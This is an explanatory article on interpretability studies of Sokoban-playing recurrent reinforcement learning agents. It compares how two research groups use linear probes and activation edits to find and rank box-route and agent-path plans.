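# Layered planning in reinforcement learning agents: what linear probes show about primary and secondary plans

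## The Sokoban agent and what it means for one plan to outrank another

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled board until every box is on a marked target. Neural networks can learn to play it well by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries moves and adjusts itself to earn more rewards and fewer penalties, without being shown any solutions. Researchers have found that they can predict moves dozens of steps ahead from such a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The activations reveal the route each box will take, the path of the agent (the figure that pushes the boxes), the box the agent will push next and, less reliably, the target it will fill next.

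A plan layer is a set of represented future moves of one kind, such as the box routes. It differs from a network layer, which is one of the stacked computing modules that make up the network. Some plan layers influence the agent's actions more than others, but the two main sets of experiments seem to disagree about which has more influence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, redirected the agent far more often by editing the box routes than by editing the agent path, which they describe as "secondary guidance". Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, succeeded more often when they edited the agent path than when they edited the box routes. Both results may well be sound, since the groups studied different networks on different boards, and "primary" can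 mean more than one thing.

### The game and the puzzle sets

The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, which makes the game hard. A box in a corner cannot be moved out. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so if there is no target along that wall, the puzzle can no longer be solved.

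Some mistakes are harder to spot. In one puzzle that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent pushes a box one square to the right, then tries to bring a second box to its target, which cuts a third box off from the only target left for it. Starting with the second box would have left room for all of them. The early push looks harmless and earns only the usual penalty for a step, and by the time the problem shows, no sequence of moves can fix it. Researchers use Sokoban to test planning because a player who sends each box to the nearest target as the chance arises will fail many puzzles that a player who works out the order beforehand will solve.

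Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The boards in these experiments have an 8×8 playable area, four boxes and four targets, and conventional search can handle them. When Taufeeque and colleagues ran A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest solutions, it needed between a few seconds and 15 minutes per puzzle on one processor. The network is interesting because it solves these puzzles without anyone having programmed a search into it.

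The puzzles come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection that a DeepMind team released in 2018. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe its three grades of difficulty in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The unfiltered set comes straight from the generator. For the medium set, they trained a small network, wiped its memory at every step, and kept only new puzzles that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a stronger network on a mixture of the easier grades and kept the first 3,332 medium puzzles that it also failed to solve in ten attempts. So "hard" in Boxoban means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which is not quite the same as hard for a person or for A*.

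### Training without a model

Reinforcement learning agents are broadly either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent has an explicit model of its world, which predicts what the board will look like after a given move, so it can try out moves in the model before committing to one. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model and uses it to run a tree search. A model-free agent has no such model and chooses moves directly from what it observes and remembers.

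The Sokoban networks are model-free and learn by a method called actor-critic. At each step the network gives two outputs, a probability for every possible move (the actor) and an estimate *v* of the total reward still to come (the critic). Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. Both groups set γ to 0.97, at which a reward fifty steps away counts for about a fifth of an immediate one. After some play, the training algorithm compares the return *g* that actually followed a move *a* with the critic's estimate, and shifts the network's weights in the direction

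(*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the move. Moves that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the others less likely. The rewards themselves are sparse: +1 for a box pushed onto a target, −1 for a box pushed off one, +10 for finishing the puzzle, and a small cost for every step. Nothing in this signal refers to routes, to paths or to an order of boxes. If the network represents such things, it does so because they helped it to earn reward.

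### The DRC network, step by step

Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the architecture that all the later work examines. A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs through all of them N times for each move. DRC(3,3) is the most important version.

To choose a move, the agent first passes the picture of the board through an encoder, a short stack of convolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter at every square, so the result at each square depends on that square and its near neighbours. The encoder outputs an array with the board's height and width and 32 channels, which means 32 numbers for each square.

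The encoded board then goes to three ConvLSTM network layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent module that keeps a state from one pass to the next. Learned gates set how much of the old content it keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on. A ConvLSTM does the same with convolutions, and its state keeps the layout of the board. Each network layer receives the encoded board, its own earlier state and the output of the network layer below. The bottom network layer has none below it, so it receives the top network layer's output from the previous pass instead.

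One run through all three network layers is a tick, and DRC(3,3) makes three ticks per move. If *s* is the complete state at the end of the previous move, *i* the encoded board and *f* one tick, the new state is

*s*′ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*, *i*), *i*), *i*).

The three network layers have different weights, but each reuses its own weights at every tick. They run in sequence for three ticks before each move, making nine stages of computation. Their filters span 3×3 squares, so a single convolution carries information only one square further. Each network layer therefore also receives a pooled summary (averages and maxima over the whole board) that reaches every square at once.

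After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's output into a single list of numbers, which a small fully connected network turns into the move probabilities and the value estimate. The state carries over to the next move, so the network does not have to work everything out again. A route that it began to represent at move 2 can still be in the state at move 20.

This design is convenient to study because the state keeps the shape of the board. Each square has its own 64 numbers per network layer (32 in the cell state, which serves as the module's memory, and 32 in the output that it passes on), so researchers can examine what the network holds at a particular square. The positions don't always line up exactly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many channels sit a square or two away from the part of the board they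 describe, and had to correct for these offsets.

### Two separately trained networks

The evidence comes from two DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, trained one. Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, trained the other in 2024 and analysed it further in 2025. Both networks learned from the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban training puzzles but differ in several ways.

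| | Cambridge network | FAR.AI network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of training | 250 million transitions (single steps of play) | 2.003 billion steps |
| Input | symbolic: for each of 8×8 squares, which of 7 contents it has | RGB image of 10×10 pixels, one per square, with the border wall |
| Available moves | four directions, or staying put | four directions |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered test puzzles solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

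The FAR.AI network had about eight times as much training and received a penalty ten times as large for each wasted step. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unknown whether either changes how the plan layers rank. The two groups are also not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote all three papers.

### From behaviour to internal plans

The claim that these networks plan was at first based only on behaviour. Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach", listing what a planning agent should be able to do and checking whether DRC could do it. They expected such an agent to handle new boards, learn from limited data and benefit from extra computation. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) failed 1% of unfiltered test puzzles, against 4% for the best rival, a large feedforward network. When trained on only 10,000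 puzzles, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on the training puzzles, while the gap for the much smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. DRC also performed better when given extra thinking steps, in which the agent sees the same board again and its chosen action has no effect.

They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. For someone who only cares how well the agent plays, perhaps it shouldn't. But as Bush and colleagues point out, a large stock of learned rules of thumb could also produce this kind of behaviour. Nor can behaviour show whether box routes matter more than the agent's path, because an observer sees only moves, and every push moves both the box and the agent.

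Looking for plans inside the network requires a stricter definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Let *z* be the network's present activations and *s* some later state of the board. A plan is *causally represented* if a simple model *m*, such as a linear classifier, meets two conditions. The first is prediction: *m* must predict the action the agent will take in *s*, *a* ≈ *m*(*z*, *s*), accurately enough on average. The second is causality: changing *z* must change the agent's later actions to match *m*'s new predictions.

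The formula includes the later board state *s* because the network can store a plan as directions attached to squares ("a box on this square goes left") rather than as a list of timed moves ("left at move 12, up at move 13"). These directions determine a sequence of actions only when combined with the positions of the boxes and the agent, which *s* provides.

Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition of a causally represented plan does not require evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues treat evaluation separately, as part of search, in which the agent generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. In 2024 they were confident that their network has a causally represented plan, and leaned,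 with low confidence, towards the view that it does no explicit search. So "the agent plans" is a stronger claim in Bush and colleagues' paper than in theirs. Both accounts require that the agent has a plan and that its behaviour depends on it, and this shared requirement matters most for ranking plan layers.

### Reading is not the same as use

Researchers use linear probes to find plans in a network's activations. They record the activations over many games, label each square with what later happened there (for instance, the direction in which a box left it), and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. For each possible label *k*, the probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ. It multiplies these weights by the activations, adds up the products to get a score, and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier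 might compute the solution itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of such a probe, because on most squares no box will ever move. Suppose that the box routes cover 12 of 64 squares. A probe that answers "never" everywhere is right on 52 of them, or 81%, and has found nothing. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

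F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. With five labels (four directions and "never"), a probe that always predicts "never" scores zero on every direction and about 0.18 overall. Bush and colleagues report macro F1. Taufeeque and colleagues pool the predictions for all labels and compute a single F1, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

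Even an excellent probe score shows only that the information is present in the network, and later stages of the computation may not use it. In Sokoban, the plan layers also overlap. To push a box left, the agent must stand to its right and step left, so the box routes reveal a good part of the agent's path, and a probe trained on one may be picking up traces of the other. Something like this seems to have happened in earlier work, since Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in their 2025 paper that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as well as on those that carry it.

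To test whether the network uses the representation a probe reads, researchers can change the activations while the agent plays so that the probe reads a different move, then check whether the agent makes that move. The causal effect is the share of interventions after which the agent acts as the edit specified. If the probe reads "left" after the edit but the agent still goes up, either the network doesn't use that representation or the edit was too crude to alter it properly. A low causal effect alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

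### Three ways to be primary

One plan layer can outrank another in influence if edits to it change the agent's behaviour more often. Taufeeque and colleagues had measured this kind of rank when they wrote in 2024 that the agent gives priority to box routes and falls back on its own path. The evidence comes from comparing interventions, and the result depends on which squares one edits, how strongly, and on which boards.

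A plan can also be primary because the network builds it before the others, in the early ticks or early moves of a game. Bush and colleagues suspected that their agent mainly plans routes from boxes to targets and then adds its own movements where needed, partly because the decoded box routes contained fewer mistakes on average. Testing this requires decoding both plans at each tick to see which settles first.

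The last possibility is dependence, where the network computes one representation from the other. Bush and colleagues expected box routes to determine the agent's path, but they inferred this from the game, where most of the difficulty lies in the boxes. Direct evidence has to come from the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues provided some in their 2025 paper, which describes connections that copy a planned push from a channel for box movement into a channel for agent movement.

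These rankings can differ, most clearly for the agent's immediate next action, which the FAR.AI network represents in dedicated channels near the end of its computation. Edits to these channels almost always change the move, so they rank first by influence. But they rank last by time and by dependence, because the network fills them last, from the plans it has already made. High influence may therefore mean only that a representation is close to the output. Box routes are further from the output than the agent path, so if edits to them still steer the agent more often, closeness to the output can't be the reason.

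## Reading planned moves with linear probes

Training a probe requires a label for every square, and the choice of label determines what counts as the plan. The labels depend on what the agent does later in the game, so the board alone is not enough to work them out.

### What the labels record

Bush and colleagues defined one label for each of two plan layers. *Box push direction*, the label for box routes, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. *Agent approach direction*, the label for the agent's path, is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means that no such push or step happens in the rest of the game.

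Taufeeque and colleagues call their two labels Box-Directions and Agent-Directions and describe them as the same as the other group's. The box labels match, but the agent labels differ. Agent-Directions is the direction in which the agent will next leave the square, while the other group's agent label describes how the agent arrives there.

A single row of squares is enough to see the difference. Suppose that the agent stands on square 1, the last unplaced box is on square 3 and its target is square 5. The agent steps right three times. The first step takes it to square 2 and moves nothing else. The second takes it to square 3 and pushes the box to 4. The third takes it to square 4, pushes the box onto the target and ends the game. At the start of this sequence, the labels are:

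| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | agent | empty | box | empty | target |
| Box pushed off (both groups) | never | never | right | right | never |
| Agent leaves (FAR.AI) | right | right | right | never | never |
| Agent arrives (Cambridge) | never | right | right | right | never |

The two pushing moves appear in both plan layers. In the FAR.AI labels, the agent's pushing moves are the box route shifted back one square, because the agent is one square behind the box as it pushes. The box leaves squares 3 and 4, and the agent leaves squares 2 and 3. In the Cambridge labels there is no shift, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Under both sets of labels, the walk from square 1 to square 2 appears only in the agent path. A probe would therefore still recover two of the agent's three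 moves from a network that represented only the box route.

The Cambridge definition is ambiguous about direction names. One sentence would label a step onto a square from its left-hand neighbour "left", while another bases the labels on the agent's direction of movement, which would make the same step "right". The table follows the second reading, which is supported by a detail in the baseline scores, described below. The choice doesn't affect how well a probe can do, because it only swaps the names of opposite directions.

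The labels also record only the next event at each square, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the labels omit the second crossing until the first is over. They don't record the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a complete plan needs that order and a path from the agent's current position to the next box.

They therefore trained two more probes. The Next-Box label is 1 on the square of the box the agent will move next and 0 on every other square. The Next-Target label is 1 on the target the agent will fill next and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the box is on square 3 and the target is square 5, but the agent has no choice to make because only one box is left. The labels become informative when several boxes and targets remain.

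### Training the classifiers

The score that a probe gives each label *k*, called a logit, combines the label's weights *w*ₖ with the numbers *g* at the square:

logitₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*.

Logistic regression, the training method, exponentiates each of the five logits and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average probability of the correct label across the training squares.

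Bush and colleagues read the cell state after the third tick of each move and trained separate probes for each of the three network layers. Some probes read the 32 numbers at one square and have 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Others read the 3×3 patch around the square and have 1,440 weights. Each probe uses the same weights at every square of the board, so it cannot learn anything about particular positions, such as that boxes in the top left corner tend to go right.

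The training data came from 3,000 games on unfiltered training puzzles and the test data from 1,000 games on unfiltered validation puzzles. The training games contained about 106,600 steps of 64 squares each. This gave about 6.8 million labelled squares for 160 weights, so the probes could hardly memorise the data. Bush and colleagues trained each probe five times from different starting weights, and the scores hardly varied.

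Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes more inputs. At each square they combined the cell state and the output of all three network layers, which makes 3 × 64 = 192 inputs. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, so the finished probe relies on fewer channels. Their games came from the hard puzzles, and they dropped the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then. Using harder puzzles presumably lowers the scores, while dropping the early steps raises them.

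Their paper justifies using hard puzzles partly by saying that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple toy puzzles. That is true of the Cambridge interventions, which used hand-built boards, but the Cambridge F1 scores come from ordinary Boxoban puzzles, though of the easiest grade.

### Scores on the Cambridge network

For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes the same way on the raw observation, which gives only the contents of each square. The table shows macro F1, calculated from the scores they list for each label.

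| What the probe reads | Agent path, one square | Agent path, 3×3 patch | Box routes, one square | Box routes, 3×3 patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Network layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Network layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board (baseline) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Linear probes can read both plan layers at every network layer, and at each one they read the box routes better than the agent path. The "never" label raises all these scores a little, because probes of the cell state score about 0.98 or higher on it. On the four directions alone, the one-square probes of network layer 2 average 0.92 for box routes and 0.82 for the agent path.

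The gap could exist even if the network represents the agent's path just as faithfully, because a walk between pushes often has several equally short versions. For example, the agent can take six shortest routes across open floor to a square two to the right and two up, and no probe can read its choice if it hasn't settled on one. A box has less freedom because the agent must be able to get behind it for every push. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may sometimes be certain to visit a square without having decided what it will do there. In the decoded plans they examined, mistakes in the agent's path were usually a few wrong arrows in a path of the right general shape, and they tended to fall on stretches where the agent walks without pushing. However, they had selected these boards because at least one network layer already held a complete plan.

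The 3×3 patches improve the baseline much more than they improve the cell-state probes, and patches of 5×5 and 7×7 squares give the same pattern. Bush and colleagues conclude that, as they had expected, the network stores what it represents about a square at the matching position of its cell state. They call this match a "spatial bijection" in the slides for their conference talk.

The match is not perfect, though. At network layer 1, the one-square probe for box routes scores 0.80 on "up" and 0.90 on "left", while the patch probe scores 0.92 to 0.93 on all four directions. A simple explanation would be that this network layer stores some directions one square away from the square they apply to, where only the patch probe can detect them. Taufeeque and colleagues later found such offsets in the FAR.AI network, but nobody seems to have checked the Cambridge network for them.

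### What the baseline rules out

The baseline tests whether the future moves can be predicted from the board alone. A box beside a target will probably go onto the target, and a probe could learn such regularities without relying on anything the network has computed. If that explained the results, a probe of the raw board would do about as well as a probe of the cell state, but it does far worse even when its input covers nine squares.

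With one square, the baseline's only input is which of seven things occupies that square, so it can give only one fixed prediction for each kind of content. Its F1 is zero for up, down and left. For "right", its precision is 0.2707 for both box routes and the agent path. Most likely it predicts "right" wherever an unplaced box stands. The agent can enter such a square only by pushing the box off it, so the two labels always coincide there, provided that "right" means movement to the right in both. The identical precision supports the reading of the agent label used above.

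However, the comparison is slightly uneven, because by the third tick information from the whole board has reached every position of the cell state, while the baseline gets only one square or nine. The gap therefore shows that the network has done some useful computation and stored the result at the square, but not that the result is a planned move. A feature such as "this square lies in a corridor that leads right, towards an open target" would also let a linear probe predict pushes to the right.

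A tighter control would be to probe an untrained DRC, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Bush and colleagues came close to this by training new probes on checkpoints saved every million transitions for the first 50 million. The scores rose mostly early in training and at 50 million were still somewhat below the finished network's, so the architecture alone can't explain the final scores. But the labels come from the agent's own behaviour, so part of the rise may only mean that a competent agent is easier to predict.

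Comparing a probe with a baseline trained on the board also cannot show whether the probe reads one quantity indirectly through another. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the critic's value estimate from the whole board's activations, and it explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the network layer. Activations averaged over the board were almost enough on their own. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which nearly determines the value because every step carries a penalty. The agent path and the box routes are similarly linked because they overlap at every push, and the published F1 scores combine pushing moves with walking moves. A score for walking moves alone would better test whether the network represents the agent path separately.

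Still, linear probes don't always detect what they are trained to detect. The FAR.AI agent sometimes paces in a circle before it touches a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect this pacing. Its F1 score was 31.0 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for a probe that always predicts pacing. They took this as a sign that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

### Other ways to label a square

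Bush and colleagues tried several alternatives to their two main labels. The simplest drops the direction and records only whether the agent will step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. If the network represented only which squares matter, and not the directions, these two-way labels should be much easier for a probe to read than the five-way ones. They were only slightly easier, so the network represents the directions too.

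Bush and colleagues also reversed the labels. *Agent exit direction* records how the agent will next leave a square, and *box approach direction* records how a box will next arrive on one. With one-square probes, box approach direction scored slightly lower than box push direction, and agent exit direction scored moderately lower than agent approach direction. They had expected this because the agent pushes boxes off squares by moving onto them.

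In the row of five squares, for example, the arrival label and the box label are the same at squares 3 and 4, so both probes can use whatever the network stores there about the push. The exit label for square 2 depends on a push that happens on square 3, so a one-square probe can read it only if the network also stores information about that push at square 2.

Taufeeque and colleagues used agent exit direction as the label. This made the task harder for their agent-path probe, at least if the two networks store such information in the same way. The label may therefore explain some of the gap they found between box routes and the agent path.

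### Scores on the FAR.AI network

Taufeeque and colleagues report F1 scores (out of 100) of 86.4 for the box routes, 72.3 for the agent path, 74.2 for the next box and 54.3 for the next target. The box routes again score higher than the agent path, on a different network and much harder puzzles, and that agreement matters more than the exact numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues pool their labels, but the paper does not make clear whether the pool includes "no visit" along with the four directions. If it does, the pooled F1 is the same as plain accuracy, which the many empty squares push up.

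The four scores have no raw-board baseline beside them. For the next box and the next target, a rough one is easy to work out. Suppose that a probe could tell only which targets are still open and marked all of them. If the agent spent equal time on each of the four boxes, the probe would mark 4, 3, 2 and then 1 target, ten in all, of which four would be correct. Its precision would be 0.4 and its recall 1, which gives

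F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57.

If the agent spent most of the game with all four targets open, the score would fall towards 0.40. Taufeeque and colleagues found a single channel that tracks unplaced boxes and unfilled targets with an F1 of 92.8, so the necessary information is available.

A next-target score of 54.3 is therefore weak evidence that the network represents which target comes next. The probe may have learned little more than which targets are open. The same strategy applied to boxes would also score roughly 40 to 57. The next-box probe reached 74.2, so the network very probably represents which box comes next. But edits based on the next-box probe redirect the agent less often than edits based on the agent-path probe, which has a slightly lower F1.

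### Fifty steps ahead

An F1 score averages over imminent and distant moves. To separate them, Taufeeque and colleagues took the box moves the agent actually made and checked how far in advance the box-route probe had predicted them. The probe correctly predicted more than 90% of these moves 50 steps ahead, which is longer than most solutions to unfiltered training puzzles (the median is 30 steps).

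The 90% figure is compatible with an overall F1 of 86.4 because the two measures count different errors. The 90% figure covers only moves that happened, so false arrows along routes the boxes never took would lower the probe's F1 but not this figure. It also covers only moves made at least 50 steps into a game, which excludes short games.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the Cambridge network holds its plan as a list of timed moves. They trained separate probes to predict the agent's action exactly 1, 2, and so on up to 10 steps ahead. Because these actions aren't tied to a particular square, each probe took the entire cell state of a network layer as input. It therefore needed 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe. The probes only slightly outperformed a baseline trained on the raw board, and Bush and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agent plans by forming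 a list of timed moves.

The test is less decisive than the square-by-square results because a whole-board probe gets one training example per step instead of 64 and has far more weights to fit. The probe also read only the cell state, whereas in the FAR.AI network the next action is easy to read from the output of the top layer. F1 scores there are 85.0 for left, 91.9 for down and 92.2 for right, and single channels do about as well as the probes. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues switched from probes to single channels for reading box and agent movements.

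The contrast is harder to dismiss for actions further ahead. Whole-board probes are poor at predicting what the agent will do within ten steps, while a probe of a single square can often predict where a box will go in fifty. We would expect this if the network stores its plan by place rather than by time. Bush and colleagues think the timed probes got their small advantage from the routes themselves. The routes could not improve their predictions much more, because a board usually holds several planned paths at once and the arrows alone don't determine which one the agent will follow first.

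## Changing a planned move by editing activations

The weights a probe uses to read a planned move also give a direction for changing it. Moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's score for the move more than moving them the same distance in any other direction.

Both groups use this direction, but for a single label their edits cover different distances.

### Two ways to edit a square

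Bush and colleagues add the whole list of weights for the chosen label *k* to the cell state at the square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The label's score then rises by *w*ₖ · *w*ₖ = ‖*w*ₖ‖², the sum of the squared weights. The rise is the same whether the network already represents the move or the opposite one.

Taufeeque and colleagues choose a target score, α, and then change the activations as little as possible to reach it. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the weights for the label, they look for the *h*′ closest to *h* that satisfies *h*′ · *p* ≥ α.

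The solution is a projection. All the points with a score of exactly α form a flat surface at right angles to *p*, and the shortest way to a flat surface is straight towards it, which here means along *p*. Any sideways movement would add distance without changing the score. So *h*′ = *h* + *cp* for some number *c*, and the new score is *h* · *p* + *c*‖*p*‖². Setting this equal to α gives *c* = (α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖². If the score is already α or higher, no change is needed and *c* is zero. Together, these two cases give

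*h*′ = *h* + *p* max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖².

Suppose a square has only two activations and *p* = (3, 4), so ‖*p*‖² = 25. With *h* = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. Raising the score to α = 10 requires *c* = (10 − 5)/25 = 0.2, which gives *h*′ = (1.6, 1.3). Adding *p* without scaling it gives (4, 4.5), with a score of 30. These edits move the activations by distances of 1 and 5, respectively. The table adds two other starting points.

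| Starting activations | Starting score | Smallest change, α = 10 | Plain addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5) | 5 | (1.6, 1.3), score 10 | (4, 4.5), score 30 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | no change, score 25 | (6, 8), score 50 |
| (−8, −4) | −40 | (−2, 4), score 10 | (−5, 0), score −15 |

Plain addition overshoots in the first two rows and falls short in the third. Taufeeque and colleagues call their edit more precise and say they needed it to see any effect on the hard Boxoban puzzles. That is plausible, because Bush and colleagues tested plain addition on boards built to a common pattern, and starting scores probably vary more across ordinary puzzles. But Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how plain addition scored on the hard puzzles.

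Both edits are limited by the quality of the probe, because they change each activation in proportion to its probe weight, even if the network doesn't use that activation to choose moves. Suppose that in the example only the first activation affects the agent, and the second only tends to be high when the first is. The smallest change raises the score by 5 points and gives the new move the full score of 10, but 3.2 of the 5 points come from the second activation and have no effect on the agent. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower success of probe-based edits, compared with edits to single channels, to correlated channels of this kind.

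### Several labels at once

A direction probe scores five labels, and raising one score may not be enough if another stays higher. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore set the chosen direction's score to α and the other four scores, including the one for "no visit", to 0. When α is 10, the probe gives the chosen direction a probability of *e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + 4), or more than 99.9%.

Moving the activations by *cp* to change the score of a label with weights *p* also changes the score of a label with weights *q* by *c*(*p* · *q*). This complicates the edit unless the two weight vectors are at right angles, in which case the second score stays the same.

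Suppose the probe's weights are (3, 4) for "up" and (4, 3) for "left". When the activations are (1, 0.5), "up" scores 5 and "left" scores 5.5, so the probe reads "left". The smallest change that raises "up" to 10 also raises "left" to 10.3, so the probe still reads "left". If the experimenter then sets "left" to 0 with the smallest possible change, the activations move to about (−0.05, 0.06) and "up" falls from 10 to about 0.1, which undoes the first edit.

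The way out is to solve for both scores together. The equations 3*x* + 4*y* = 10 and 4*x* + 3*y* = 0 give roughly (−4.3, 5.7), which is 7.4 away from the starting point, compared with 1 for the edit to "up" alone. In general, if the rows of a matrix *W* are the labels' weights and *t* lists the desired scores, the smallest joint change is

*h*′ = *h* + *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹(*t* − *Wh*),

provided that no row is a combination of the others. The matrix *WW*ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of labels. When the different labels don't overlap, the formula reduces to separate edits added together. The more similar two labels' weights are, the further the activations must move to separate their scores, and the more the edit disturbs everything else stored at the square.

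Plain addition doesn't avoid the problem, because adding *w*ₖ changes the score of every other label *j* by *w*ⱼ · *w*ₖ. This change will often be a helpful decrease, since training a probe tends to push the weights of rival labels apart, but a decrease isn't guaranteed.

### How strong an edit should be

A score of 10 is enough to make the probe almost certain, but the most effective edits often pushed the score higher. The probe isn't part of the network, whose later computations have their own weights and thresholds, so an edit that makes the probe almost certain may still be too weak to change the agent's move. Taufeeque and colleagues searched over values of α for each probe and chose 30 for the box routes, 10 for the agent path, 40 for the next box and 30 for the next target.

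The distance the activations move is a fairer measure of an edit's strength than these values. For a single label, that distance is (α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖, which depends on the length of the weight vector and on the starting activations. Doubling all of a probe's weights would double its scores without changing the network, so the larger values for the box routes don't mean that those routes need an edit three times as strong as the agent path does.

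If α is too low, the agent tends to behave as before. If it is too high, the activations take values that the network never encountered in training, and the agent starts to act at random. Bush and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they multiplied *w*ₖ by a strength factor before adding it. (They also call this factor α, but it scales a vector, whereas the α above is a target score.) They used a factor of 1 in their main experiment. In further tests on the same boards, the success rate fell when the factor was too low or too high. Editing more squares along the intended route helped when the factor was low but hurt when it was high, which suggests that the total size of the edit matters as well as its strength at each square. They needed a factor of 4 for two other Sokoban agents, a DRC with nine network layers and a network without recurrence.

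The intervention strength can affect how the plan layers rank. A fixed factor of 1 raises each label's score by ‖*w*ₖ‖², which differs between probes, so it may work better for one plan layer than another. Choosing the best strength for each probe removes this bias but slightly overstates every probe's results, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to chance.

### Average and best-case causal effect

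Taufeeque and colleagues report both an average and a best-case causal effect. For the average, they count every intervention separately. For the best case, they test all three alternatives to the direction the box would have gone and count a success if at least one works without causing a naive deadlock. They evaluated the average on 24,000 data points and the best case on 8,000, which is consistent with each best-case result combining three interventions.

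A naive deadlock is a push that obviously makes the puzzle unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when the box must leave that wall to reach its target. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because edits to the box routes seemed to work only when they didn't lead to such a deadlock.

It isn't obvious how to count these refusals. Perhaps the network represented the edited push but another part of the computation blocked it, in which case the refusal is weak evidence about whether the agent normally follows its box routes. But a plan has less control over behaviour if the network can override it. The average counts refusals as failures, while the best-case measure leaves them out as long as another direction works. The choice of measure matters more for box routes than for the agent path, because a bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, while a wrong step without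 a push usually just wastes time.

The average and the best case can even rank the influence of two representations in opposite orders. Suppose edits to one representation succeed in exactly one of the three directions at each of ten positions. Its average is 33% and its best case is 100%. Edits to another representation succeed in all three directions at four positions and in none at the other six, so it scores 40% on both measures. If no successful edit causes a deadlock, the average is always at least a third of the best-case score and never higher than that score.

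Giving each position three chances also makes accidental success more likely, so the baseline for a best-case score is above zero. An agent that picked one of its four moves at random would make the specified move 25% of the time. Over three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. This figure applies to edits that specify the agent's next step. The chance of accidentally moving a box in a given direction is different.

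The choice of test positions also affects the scores. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the channels for agent movement affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they had not removed the pushing steps from their test. If 40% of the steps were pushes, complete control over walking would score only 60%. Pushing steps would also lower the agent-path probe's score if its test included them. For box routes, refusals to enter a deadlock lower the average.

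Bush and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the agent solves the entire puzzle by the longer route they chose. This requires many correct moves instead of one, but they also keep editing throughout the game, and their boards offer only a short route and a long one. Their percentages therefore measure something different from the other group's.

### Random vectors as a control

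An edit might change the agent's behaviour simply by disturbing the network, whatever the edit's direction. To check this, Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions with weights from untrained, randomly initialised probes. They scaled these random vectors to about the same length as the trained ones, since a longer vector would disturb the network more.

In the 32 dimensions of a square's cell state, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. The control, a random vector as long as *w*ₖ, therefore disturbs the cell state by the same amount as *w*ₖ but typically changes the label's score by only about ‖*w*ₖ‖²/√32, which is 18% of the change from *w*ₖ. It is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

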